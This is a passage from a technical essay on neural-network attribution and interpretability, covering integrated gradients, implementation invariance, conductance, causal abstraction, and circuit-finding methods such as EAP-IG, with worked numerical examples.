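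Even a change in how software stores images can affect the result. Pieter-Jan Kindermans and co-authors tested attribution methods by adding a constant to every input and adjusting the first layer's biases to cancel it. Suppose one network computes 2x₁ + x₂, and another computes 2u₁ + u₂ − 3, where u₁ = x₁ + 1 and u₂ = x₂ + 1. For the input (3, 1), the second network receives (4, 2), and both output 7.

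| Network and baseline | Attributions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Original, baseline (0, 0) | (6, 1) | 7 |
| Shifted, baseline (0, 0) | (8, 2) | 10 |
| Shifted, baseline (1, 1) | (6, 1) | 7 |

The attributions stay the same if the user moves the baseline along with the data, but they change if she keeps a baseline of zeros, because zeros now stand for a different input. For example, an all-zero image is black if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but grey if they run from −1 to 1.

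Again, this does not violate implementation invariance, since the two networks give different outputs when they receive the same numbers. Their outputs are equal only if we match each input with its shifted version. Affine scale invariance, one of the axioms in the repaired uniqueness theorems, covers this case, and integrated gradients satisfies it if we shift the baseline too.

### Nearly equal outputs and different gradients

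Separately trained networks usually have outputs that are close rather than equal. Suraj Srinivas argues in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* that close outputs do not guarantee close gradient attributions, even when the outputs are close on every input and not only on the data. Two models can agree at infinitely many points and still have very different gradients, because training controls their outputs but not their gradients.

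A reader of his post asked whether the problem persists for integrated gradients, which compares the input with a reference point. It can. Compare x₁ with

G(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.001 × sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂))

The two functions never differ by more than 0.001. But wherever x₁ = x₂, the gradient of G is (11, −10), while that of x₁ is (1, 0). This holds at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the integrated gradients at (1, 1) are also 11 and −10 instead of 1 and 0. Averaging the gradient along the line only removes the effect of ripples that run along it, not across it. Completeness still holds, since both pairs add up to 1.

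Srinivas's remedy is to train models to be smoother and more robust, so that small changes in the input have small effects. A classical inequality supports the case for smoothness. If two functions of one variable never differ by more than ε, and neither function's slope changes at a rate above L, their slopes differ by at most 2√(εL). With ε = 0.001 and L = 1, the bound is about 0.06. The function G's gradient can differ so much only because its slope changes extremely fast.

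This kind of smoothness does not help with models that agree only on the data. The models x₁ and x₂ have constant slopes, so they are as smooth as possible, yet their attributions have nothing in common. Minimizing the size of the gradient itself would help. Among the linear models that agree with x₁ on the data, (x₁ + x₂)/2 has the smallest gradient, so a training method that favors small gradients would arrive at this model, whose attributions are ½ and ½. The elastic net in the gene experiment works in a similar way, and its success there is some evidence for the approach. However, the approach changes the model and does not explain one that is already trained.

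Srinivas cites his own 2023 paper with Sebastian Bordt as evidence from image networks, and reports that regularised training makes gradients more "perceptually aligned", meaning that they look more like something a person would recognise. But a map that looks right can still be wrong about the model. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a digit classifier that relied on a patch in the corner of each image, whose brightness indicated the correct label. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced more convincing maps than expected gradients, even though expected gradients correctly highlighted the patch.

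It is also possible to alter a model's gradients deliberately while leaving its predictions on ordinary data almost unchanged.

### Two programs for the same function

Two networks that are equal on all inputs can still get different attributions in practice, because software calculates derivatives from a program. For example, the discussion of the uniqueness theorems gave two ways of writing max(x₁, x₂) with a ReLU. At (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, software gives (1, 0) for one and (0, 1) for the other. It gives the same two results for the models x₁ and x₂, but those models are not equal everywhere, while the two versions of max are.

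*A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2020) explains why this happens. Bolte and Pauwels wrote the ReLU in three ways in TensorFlow and computed the derivative of each at 0.

| Program | Derivative reported at 0 |
|---|---|
| ReLU(t) | 0 |
| ReLU(−t) + t | 1 |
| The average of the two programs above | ½ |

Subtracting the first program from the second gives a program that always outputs 0 but has a reported derivative of 1 at t = 0. A programmer can add a multiple of it to any other program to make the reported derivative at a chosen point any number, without changing the function. Bolte and Pauwels conclude that no useful rule that takes only the function as its input can reproduce the derivatives the software reports.

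Janzing and colleagues remark in a footnote that implementation invariance is pointless if it concerns functions rather than algorithms. This distinction matters in practice at corners, because the software works with the algorithm.

Bolte and Pauwels prove that the reported derivatives are correct almost everywhere for a broad class of functions that includes ReLU networks. They also prove that integrating these derivatives along a straight line gives the exact change in output, so completeness still holds. The usual check that attributions add up to this change therefore cannot detect the problem, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) both add up to 1.

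How much the attributions change depends on whether the path crosses a corner or runs along it. For f at (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the path crosses a corner at its midpoint, and with 100 steps, one point falls exactly on the corner. If the output neuron of f uses the ordinary ReLU, the sum gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5. If it uses ReLU(−t) + t, the sum gives 1.53 and −0.51. The difference shrinks as the number of steps grows, because only one point is affected.

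If the path runs along a corner, as it does for the maximum, more steps don't help. Bolte and Pauwels show that such corners are essentially harmless in training, because training from random weights almost never ends at the false solutions they create. But attribution paths are not random in this way. Many image networks take the maximum over small groups of neighbouring values. In a plain area of a photograph, such as a clear sky, these values may be equal, and they stay equal as the whole image darkens to black. Which of them gets the gradient then depends on the software.

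Moving the baseline slightly makes the two programs for the maximum give the same attributions again. On the path from (0.001, 0) to (1, 1), x₁ is larger than x₂ until the endpoint, and both programs give the attributions 0.999 and 0. From (0, 0.001), both give 0 and 0.999. But a change of 0.001 in each baseline coordinate moves the entire attribution from one feature to the other.

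## Is there a fact about which computation a network performs?

The objection to implementation invariance is that attributions leave out how a network computes its output. This assumes that there is a definite computation to leave out. At the level of individual neurons, there is. Anyone with the weights can calculate every neuron's value on any input, and these values show that f subtracts 1 after its first ReLU and g subtracts it before. But a full record of neuron values is no easier to understand than the network itself. Researchers who study mechanisms want a shorter description, such as "it compares a with b, then compares the larger with c", and it is less clear that the neurons determine which short description is correct.

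### Many explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on a network small enough for them to try almost every explanation. They trained the network, which has two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute exclusive or. They define an explanation as logic gates, such as AND and OR, together with the neurons that carry out each gate. Researchers search for such explanations in two main ways.

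One way to identify a network's computation starts with finding a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers after we remove everything else. The next step is to work out which gates the circuit's neurons implement. Méloux and colleagues tested every candidate circuit and found 85 that made no mistakes. On average, they found 535.8 ways per circuit to assign gates that fit the neurons' values.

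An example of our own shows how one neuron could fit several gates. Suppose two neurons in the first layer compute u = 2x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ + 2x₂, and later neurons compute the answer from u and v.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | u | v | Exclusive or |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0 |

To read u as a gate, we choose a cut-off above which it counts as 1. A cut-off of 0.5 makes u an OR gate, 1.5 makes it a copy of x₁, and 2.5 makes it an AND gate. The same cut-offs make v an OR gate, a copy of x₂, or an AND gate. We can get the right answer on all four inputs if u is OR and v is AND, if u is AND and v is OR, or if u copies x₁ and v copies x₂.

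The other, stricter way starts with an algorithm and tests it with interchange interventions, which replace internal values with those from a run on another input. Suppose the later neurons in the example compute s = (u + v)/3 and t = ReLU(s − 1), and the output is s − 2t. If we run the network on (0, 0) but set u to 1, its value on (0, 1), the output is ⅓, which rounds to 0. If u were OR and v were AND, the output should be 1. Similar swaps rule out the other two readings.

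However, Méloux and colleagues found that many explanations of their own network also pass the stricter test. They tried only two algorithms. Both passed every swap, and they fitted the network in a total of 159 different ways. Adding the 45,543 readings from the first search gives 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

These totals partly reflect the counting method. If a network carries out the same step in two places, each place counts as a separate explanation, although both may be correct. The result that two different algorithms passed is harder to dismiss. Still, exclusive or has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so an explanation has to fit only a few facts.

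They then repeated the searches on other networks. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one explanation in the algorithm search, and none had exactly one in the circuit search. The circuit counts are too low because the researchers had to skip the largest circuits. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. The researchers had expected this, since each gate would have less of the network to itself. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

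Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that we should reject an explanation merely because it has one more node than another, completely different one.

Méloux and colleagues argue that an explanation can still help people predict or control a network even if other explanations would do so equally well. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different underlying entities but predict the same results. For those who insist on a unique explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as accounting for all of the network's states and justifying whatever the explanation leaves out.

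### Translations that do the algorithm's work

In larger networks, many neurons often encode a variable jointly. Researchers therefore translate a layer's values into new coordinates and look for the variables there. The translation has to be reversible so that an experimenter can change one coordinate, translate back, and run the rest of the network. Most researchers use linear translations such as rotations, on the hypothesis that networks encode information linearly, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the translation to be linear.

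Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens without the restriction. If the translation can be any reversible function, and the tests insert only values that arise from actual inputs, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets these conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are, or images whose pixels have finitely many values.
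- No two inputs produce the same values in any layer, so every layer retains all the information about the input.
- In every layer, there are values that lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

Small ReLU networks can violate the second condition. The network that finds the largest of three numbers from ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b) and ReLU(c) has the same first-layer values, 0, 5 and 3, for the inputs (1, 5, 3) and (2, 5, 3). Sutter and colleagues prove that the condition almost surely holds for transformers with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding.

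The theorem holds because every layer retains the input. A complicated enough translation can therefore recover the input from the layer's values, run the algorithm itself, and write the intermediate results into the new coordinates. When the experimenter changes one of these coordinates, the reverse translation can set the layer to values that produce the output the algorithm would give. The third condition guarantees that such values exist.

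This is a problem for the objection to implementation invariance. If translations are unrestricted, two networks that compute the same function, meet the conditions, and have room for the same algorithms also count as implementing the same algorithms. Causal abstraction could not then distinguish a network that compares a with b first from one that compares b with c first. Mechanistic researchers criticize attribution methods for the same failing.

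The theorem proves only that a suitable translation exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They compared linear translations, nonlinear ones computed by a reversible neural network, and no translation. They measured how often the network's output matched the algorithm's after an interchange intervention, on examples held out from the translation's training.

Their first task was to decide whether two pairs of items were either both matching or both non-matching. With linear translations, the match between a trained three-layer network and the expected algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which a researcher might have taken as evidence about where the network stores its comparisons. With nonlinear translations, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80 per cent even for a network with random weights. But an algorithm that first copies one item and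 then computes the answer in a single step matched only about half the time with every kind of translation. They attribute this low match to the limited capacity of the translations they trained.

The second task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Each sentence names two people and then says that one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second, and outputs the other name. Only the two larger models learned the task, but nonlinear translations could match the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect when the models' weights were random.

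These results go beyond the theorem, whose last condition is that the network solves the task. They also show fairly directly that the translation can supply the algorithm, since a model that cannot do the task is not running an algorithm that does it. The trained translations worked on new sentences, but failed when those sentences contained names absent from the training data.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If we permit only linear translations, we may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, and researchers have found such encodings in small networks. Permitting every translation makes the test uninformative, and there is no principled way to choose a limit between the two. In the largest model they studied, the match with linear translations improved roughly as the model learned the task. They think this suggests linear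 encoding, but say they cannot make the argument formal. Even linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they too may contribute something the model lacks.

Limiting researchers to linear translations would also fail to remove the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found. They matched gates directly to neurons, which amounts to using the identity map, the simplest linear translation.

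### Two inputs that are always equal

The choice of inputs also creates ambiguity. A forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes a model with two inputs that always have the same value.

In a version with one intermediate value, the model takes inputs x₁ and x₂, computes m = x₁, and outputs y = m, so x₂ affects neither m nor y. Only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. Someone proposes a simpler description, in which one input determines an intermediate value and that value determines the output, but she matches the description's input to x₂.

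| Test | Output that the description predicts | Output of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Run on (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Run on (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Run on (0, 0), set m to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run on (1, 1), set m to 0 | 0 | 0 |

The description passes every test, so it counts as a causal abstraction of the model, although it names the wrong input as the cause. The error would appear at (0, 1), where the description predicts 1 and the model outputs 0.

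Integrated gradients gives the right answer here, crediting only the input that the model uses, as it did with the duplicated measurement in the previous section. So a method that ignores the graph can identify a cause that a test of the mechanism misses, if the method uses the function's behavior at inputs that the test leaves out.

In the comments, one reader objected that all causal models need assumptions about their inputs. For any description that passes on the inputs we have tried, we can construct a model that behaves the same on those inputs and differently on the next one. The post's author agreed, and thought researchers should work out which assumptions would make their methods reasonable. But the author's main complaint was that the description misrepresents the mechanism even on inputs where it predicts correctly.

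Another reader suggested adding the condition x₁ = x₂ to the description. Models sometimes learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on adversarial ones, so the reader wanted to allow explanations that hold only under stated conditions. The author replied that the condition would make the description's predictions correct but not make it a good explanation of the mechanism.

I think the author is right about this model, because its graph connects only x₁ to the output. But confirming by experiment that x₁ is the cause requires changing one input without the other, and the puzzle excludes such inputs. The obvious remedy is to test explanations on inputs outside the data wherever the network accepts them.

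### The triviality argument and a reply

Philosophers debated a similar problem decades ago, as Geiger and colleagues summarise in their 2025 paper on computational explanation. On an early view, a physical system runs a program if we can map its successive states to the program's. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that this view makes the claim that a system runs a program trivial, because such mappings are too easy to find. David Chalmers responded by requiring that the system have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those of the program. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a stronger triviality argument, because it applies to causal abstraction, which already requires matching causal relations.

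Geiger and colleagues give an example in which a permissive translation equates two circuits that compute the same function differently. The first is the earlier circuit with four inputs, which checks whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether these results agree. The second has a gate D₁ that checks whether the first two inputs match, and a gate D₂ that computes the final answer directly from all four. No gate in the second circuit compares just the last two inputs. But the last two match exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal, so a reversible translation converts the second circuit into the first.

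But this makes simple interventions complicated. In the first circuit, we can set the result of the first comparison to "no match" by fixing one gate. To get the same effect in the second circuit, we have to set D₁ to 0 and rewire D₂ so that it outputs 1 exactly when the last two inputs differ.

Geiger and colleagues accept that the second circuit implements the algorithm of the first, relative to a class of translations that includes this one. They are inclined to accept any class of translations, because even a strange translation gives an experimenter control. For every change to the algorithm, some change to the system has the predicted effect. But they deny that every true claim about implementation is a good explanation.

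Their reason is that people rarely want to explain one fixed set of behaviours. People have usually seen only a sample of what a system does, and want to predict what it will do with new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures of shapes and faces are alike in this way. If we explain this by saying that she compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, we should expect her to succeed with arrows that point up or down as well. A translation fitted only to shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect this. To support such predictions, a description has to use variables that the system itself applies to new cases.

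Some evidence supports this answer. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and others, who located variables with linear translations and used them to predict how well a model would perform on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira. The experiment with new names also supports it, because translations that fitted the algorithm to a model almost perfectly were useless once the names changed.

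They also make the weaker point that the strange translations are hard to find, saying that even multi-layer reversible networks could not learn them. This is true of the algorithm that copies one item first, but for the other algorithms Sutter and colleagues tried, such networks learned translations that worked almost perfectly.

If we accept this reply, the best explanation of a network depends partly on what we want to predict. Two researchers with different aims could prefer different descriptions of the same network without either being wrong.

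### Asking whether two networks use the same algorithm

It may be easier to tell whether two networks use the same algorithm than to say what the algorithm is. To make this comparison, Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose calling two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. An interpretation here is an algorithm at a chosen level of detail.

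They allow for approximate equivalence by measuring the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of implementations. This is the largest distance from any implementation in either set to the closest one in the other set.

The result depends on the translations we permit and on the level of detail, and Sun and Toneva describe two extremes. At one extreme, the interpretation is the network's entire graph and we allow only one translation, so exactly one setting of the weights implements it. At the other, the interpretation specifies only the outputs and we allow every translation, so any network with those outputs implements it, which brings us back to implementation invariance.

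A procedure called Congruity estimates equivalence in practice. For each network, it produces variants by altering components that do not matter to the task. It then checks whether the network's hidden values are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of hidden values count as similar if a linear map can nearly convert each into the other. If both networks use the same algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

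Sun and Toneva first tested this procedure on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six transformers by hand, four that sort the list and two that detect duplicates by counting. They then made 100 variants of each, changing the weights and architecture but keeping the algorithm. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. The procedure therefore distinguished networks that gave similar answers by different methods, without using any information about what those methods were.

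They also compared language models on naming the recipient. Earlier researchers had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. The scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high. The families differ in more than their circuits, so this is weaker evidence than the result from the hand-written networks.

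In a third test, they compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech. The score was 0.48 over all tokens. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they had expected because these depend heavily on grammar.

The work of Méloux and colleagues exposes a weakness in this procedure. Someone has to decide which components do not matter before producing variants, and different circuits that work equally well imply different decisions.

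Sun and Toneva also prove how hidden values constrain equivalence. Let d be the difference between two networks' hidden values under linear conversion. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the errors from summarising each network by its hidden values, and Δ a bound on the difference between their outputs. Let L measure how strongly a small change in the circuit can affect the hidden values. If the distance between the two interpretations is less than ε, then

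ε ≥ (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ)/(L + 1)

For example, if d is 1, the three errors add up to 0.2 and L is 1, then ε is at least 0.4. Very different hidden values therefore rule out near-equivalence. Similar hidden values are less conclusive, because the corresponding upper bound also includes how much the implementations of each interpretation differ from one another. If these differences are large, two networks can have similar hidden values but quite different interpretations.

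### Which differences should count

Mechanistic researchers also ignore some differences between networks. Nobody would say that reordering a network's neurons changes how it computes its output, and rescaling one of them doesn't change a causal abstraction.

Causal scrubbing is a method for testing hypotheses about a network's mechanisms. The researcher replaces the network's internal values with those it computes on other inputs that her hypothesis treats as interchangeable, and measures how much the network's performance changes. Before the test, she may replace the function she wants to explain with any other function that gives the same output on every input, and explain that one instead.

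This rule is useful because it lets a researcher duplicate a neuron that feeds two later steps and give each copy its own role. She can also rewrite (x₁ + x₂)² as x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂ and claim that the first two terms matter and the last is noise. But the rule also lets her replace f with g, or even replace a network with a table of its outputs. The hypothesis that a network subtracts 1 before its first ReLU could then pass the test on f, which subtracts it afterwards. Passing therefore supports a claim about the original graph only if the rewriting kept the steps that the claim is about.

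Methods can be implementation invariant to different degrees. The axiom requires full invariance, where the explanation stays the same under every change that preserves the function. A partially invariant method ignores some of these changes and responds to others. If a method has no invariance, any change to the weights or the graph can change its explanation, as when the explanation is just a list of the weights.

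The table compares four methods on the networks that find the largest of three numbers. P compares a with b first, and Q compares b with c first. "P rewired" makes the same comparisons as P but reverses the subtraction in the second comparison. The LRP results are for the input (2, 5, 3). The causal abstractions match variables to neurons in the obvious way.

| Change to the network | Integrated gradients | LRP, γ-rule | Causal abstraction | List of weights |
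|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder or rescale P's hidden neurons | same | same | same | different |
| P to P rewired | same | different | same | different |
| P to Q | same | same | different | different |

LRP and causal abstraction are both partially invariant, but they differ on the last two rows. Unlike LRP, causal abstraction depends on the order of comparison. If we allowed causal abstraction any reversible translation, and the networks met the theorem's conditions, every entry in its column would be "same".

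Full invariance hides every internal difference, but one advantage is that nobody has to decide which differences matter. Critics of the axiom must decide, and most have relied on intuition. For example, they treat the order of comparison as part of the algorithm but the scale of a neuron as a detail. Geiger and colleagues' emphasis on prediction suggests a better criterion, which is to keep a difference if it affects something the user needs to predict.

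By that standard, the right amount of invariance varies even for one set of equivalent networks, such as f, its rescaled version and g. A person who only receives their outputs can treat all three as the same. An engineer who plans to raise the bias to +1 has to distinguish g from the other two, and one who plans to train the networks further has to distinguish all three.

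## Attribution between internal parts, and replacement models that match outputs

Integrated gradients can reveal some of a network's internal steps if we split the network into parts, such as its layers, and attribute each part's output to its inputs. Each part is a function, so implementation invariance still applies to it, and two parts that compute the same function get the same attributions. But two networks with equal outputs can consist of different parts, and then the axiom does not require their internal attributions to match.

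### Where the cuts fall

Networks P, which computes max(max(a, b), c), and Q, which computes max(a, max(b, c)), compute the same function. At (5, 2, 3), with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients for the whole network gives all the credit to a in both cases. The results differ when each network is split after its inner maximum and the method is applied to the second part. In P, the second part takes the larger of the inner maximum (5) and c (3), so the inner maximum gets an attribution of 5. In Q, the second part takes the larger of a (5) and the inner maximum (3), so the inner maximum gets 0. These attributions show that a goes through the inner maximum in P but bypasses it in Q.

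This cut does not distinguish P from its rewired version, which makes the same comparisons but reverses the last subtraction. Both compute max(m, c) after the inner maximum m. A cut just after the last ReLU does distinguish them, because P computes c + ReLU(m − c) = 2 + 3, while the rewired version computes m + ReLU(c − m) = 5 + 0. So the choice of cuts determines which differences between equivalent networks can show up in the attributions.

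Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues give a general formula in *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024). Let z be the list of values in one layer, and let Gᵢ be the function that computes value i in the next layer from them. With a baseline of zero, the attribution of value i to value j is

Aᵢⱼ = zⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∂Gᵢ(αz)/∂zⱼ dα

This is the ordinary formula for integrated gradients, with a layer in place of the input and a hidden value in place of the network's output.

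We can apply it to the output neurons of f and g at (3, 1). The hidden neurons of f have values 3 and 1, and its output neuron computes ReLU(z₁ − 1 − z₂), which is positive along half of the line from zero, so the attributions are 1.5 and −0.5. The hidden neurons of g have values 2 and 1, and its output neuron computes ReLU(z₁ − z₂), which is positive along the whole line, so the attributions are 2 and −1. If we instead attribute to the inputs of the hidden ReLUs, using their values at input (0, 0) as the baseline, the attributions are 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

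DeepLIFT also gave (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g, because its Rescale rule amounts to applying integrated gradients to each neuron separately and chaining the results. The chained result violates implementation invariance even though each step satisfies it.

The attributions also depend on how biases are treated. Bushnaq and colleagues treat the bias as one more incoming value, which also grows from zero along the line. In f, the attributions then become 3 and −1, and the bias gets −1. This choice reduces computation because the slopes of a layer of ReLUs do not change along a line from zero, so one gradient replaces the whole integral.

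### Conductance

The idea of using integrated gradients inside a network goes back to Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, two of whom had proposed the axiom a year earlier. Their measure, conductance, is the share of the attribution that flows through a given hidden neuron. For a neuron with value y it is

Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

with both derivatives taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′). The chain rule splits the gradient for each input into one term per neuron in the layer, and conductance collects the terms that belong to y. The conductances of any one layer therefore add up to F(x) − F(x′), which is completeness again.

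Conductance moves the input along a straight line and tracks the resulting hidden values, whereas the layer formula moves the hidden values themselves in a straight line. In g, for example, the hidden neuron for x₁ stays at zero for the first third of the input's path and then rises to 2. A follow-up paper, *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018), derived the equivalence between conductance and a path method. Each input of f and g reaches the output through a single hidden neuron, so that neuron's conductance equals the input's integrated gradient. The conductances are 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks, so conductance does not distinguish f from g, although it does distinguish P from Q.

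Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with three simpler scores for a hidden neuron: its activation, its activation times the gradient, and the average gradient along the path (called internal influence). Each of these three scores can mislead. For example, if a network computes y = −x and then outputs y, the output falls from 0 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 1. The conductance of y is also −1, but its internal influence is +1.

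They then removed filters (groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places) from an Inception network with 5,484 of them. For each of 100 photographs, they removed filters in order of conductance, highest first, until the predicted label changed. This took 3.7 filters on average and never more than 16. When they ranked filters by internal influence instead, removing the top ten changed the label for only 5 of the 100 photographs.

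Activation times gradient correlated more strongly than conductance with the effect of removing single filters (0.92 against 0.79). Dhamdhere and colleagues had warned that this test artificially favours activation times gradient, because removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient. In a separate test, they trained small classifiers on the filters that each method ranked highest. With five filters, average accuracy over four tasks was 69 per cent for conductance and 57 per cent for activation times gradient. With twenty, it was 88 per cent and 84 per cent.

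Dhamdhere and colleagues do not claim that conductance is the only measure with its properties. They call it mathematically natural.

### An axiom about coordinates

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a stronger claim for the layer formula in *Interpretability*, a post explaining the reasoning behind the work of Bushnaq and colleagues. The post restates four familiar axioms for a pair of layers (implementation invariance, completeness, dummy and linearity) and adds a fifth.

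The values in a hidden layer form a vector, which we can describe using any set of perpendicular directions. If we choose the directions so that the vector lies along one of them, the fifth axiom requires that direction to get all of the attribution and the others to get none. The post argues that hidden layers have no obviously preferred set of directions, so any structure that matters for the computation should not depend on which set we pick.

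A small example shows how this favours the straight line. Let the layer's value be (1, 1) and let the next value be z₁² − z₂², which is zero both there and at the baseline (0, 0). If the coordinates are rotated so that one axis runs along the diagonal, the vector (1, 1) lies on that axis. The straight line from the baseline also stays on it, so the perpendicular coordinate never changes and receives zero attribution. A path that raises z₁ first and then z₂ leaves the diagonal and returns to it. This path attributes 1 to the diagonal and −1 to the perpendicular direction, although the vector has no component in that direction.

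The post's proof sketch starts from Friedman's theorem, according to which the first four axioms allow only averages of attributions along monotone paths. It then constructs a map between layers for which every monotone path except the straight line gives positive attribution to some direction with zero activation. No monotone path gives negative attribution for this map, so averaging cannot cancel the error. But the sketch has the same gap that Lundstrom and colleagues found in the original uniqueness claim, because the four axioms also allow non-monotone paths.

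The post does not specify a baseline. Zero is simple, but a sigmoid (an S-shaped function) outputs ½ when its input is zero, so a baseline of zero in one layer does not produce zero in the next. Averages over the data have the same problem. If a ReLU receives −1 and 1 equally often, its average input is 0 and its average output is ½, but ReLU(0) is 0.

Readers of the post questioned the axioms as well as the details. One was sceptical of integrated gradients altogether, because he saw no reason to care about the gradient near the baseline and did not think attributions need to be complete. The author replied that numbers without any such bound hardly count as attributions, but was not confident and pointed out having only called the method "decent" in the title.

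For one pair of values, setting one to its baseline and measuring the effect on the other is faster than integrated gradients. But scoring every pair between two layers of 1,000 values each takes about a million runs of the network that way, while integrated gradients takes about 1,000 backward passes for each step along the line.

A third reader thought that single inputs might be more informative than averages over a dataset. The author replied that, under the fifth axiom, the direction that matters in a layer for a single input is always the direction of the layer's own vector, so every input would get its own "feature". Apollo therefore combines many inputs by taking the square root of the average squared attribution, which does not satisfy completeness.

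Bushnaq and colleagues tested this approach in new coordinates, chosen to discard directions that don't affect later layers and to keep the connections between layers sparse. The new coordinates helped on a modular addition network and an image classifier. On GPT-2 small and another language model, the connections stayed dense and the directions were no easier to interpret than those from a standard method.

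### Finding circuits in language models

Integrated gradients has had more success in language models as a faster way to estimate the effects of interventions. To find a circuit, researchers often use activation patching, an interchange intervention that replaces the values of one component at a time with values from a slightly different text. Each component needs its own run, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 small. An attribution method can estimate all of these effects at once.

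Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, average the gradient at ten points on a straight line between a component's two values. They found this clearly more accurate than using a single gradient in the early parts of the model, where the single gradient often underestimated the component's effect.

Marks and colleagues use the units of a sparse autoencoder as components, rather than neurons. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the values in a layer as a sum of a few readable units, each of which ideally stands for one concept, plus an error term. This sum replaces the original values in the computation graph. Because the two are equal, the network still computes the same function, and integrated gradients from input to output would give exactly the same result. But the graph has new parts, and the method can now give each of them an attribution.

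In a language model with 70 million parameters, fewer than 100 of the autoencoder's units accounted for most of the model's ability to match a verb to its subject. It took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of that ability. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the autoencoder's units, because some nodes in their circuits are error terms, which contain whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

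Marks and colleagues also used such a circuit to repair a classifier. The classifier had to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies, but gender predicted profession perfectly in its training data. A person looked through the units in the circuit and switched off those that responded to gender. Accuracy on the group with the worst results, such as male nurses or female professors, rose from 24 to 76 per cent, and further training raised it to 89. The attributions to internal parts made it possible to identify which units to edit, which a list of important words would not have done.

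Hanna and colleagues score the connections with a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). They move the model's input vectors, rather than its hidden values, in a straight line from one text to the other, and average the gradient over five points on that line. A connection's score is this average gradient multiplied by the total change in the value the connection carries.

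On six tasks they kept only the best-scoring connections, replaced the rest with values from the other text, and measured how much of the original behaviour survived, which they call faithfulness. When the task was to name a capital's country, faithfulness was at least 0.2 higher with EAP-IG than with the single-gradient version at every circuit size. On subject-verb agreement, the single-gradient circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 connections. EAP-IG did less well than real interventions on the task of naming a recipient. Measured by the difference between the two names' scores, its circuits levelled off at 0.6, while circuits from real interventions passed 0.8.

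These methods all average gradients along a line, but their scores on f and g differ from method to method. The table shows the scores for the two hidden neurons at (3, 1), with the baseline (0, 0) and many steps.

| Method | What moves in a straight line | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | the input | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Layer formula | the hidden values | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
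| EAP-IG | the input | (1.5, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) |

The last entry adds up to 0.5, although the output rises by 1. In g, the hidden neuron for x₁ rises only in the last two thirds of the path, but EAP-IG multiplies that rise by a gradient averaged over the full path. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, credits EAP-IG with completeness, but this example shows that completeness does not carry over from inputs to hidden neurons. This may not matter much for ranking connections. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG scores correlated better with the effects of interventions than single-gradient scores did, although they did not consistently estimate those effects more accurately.

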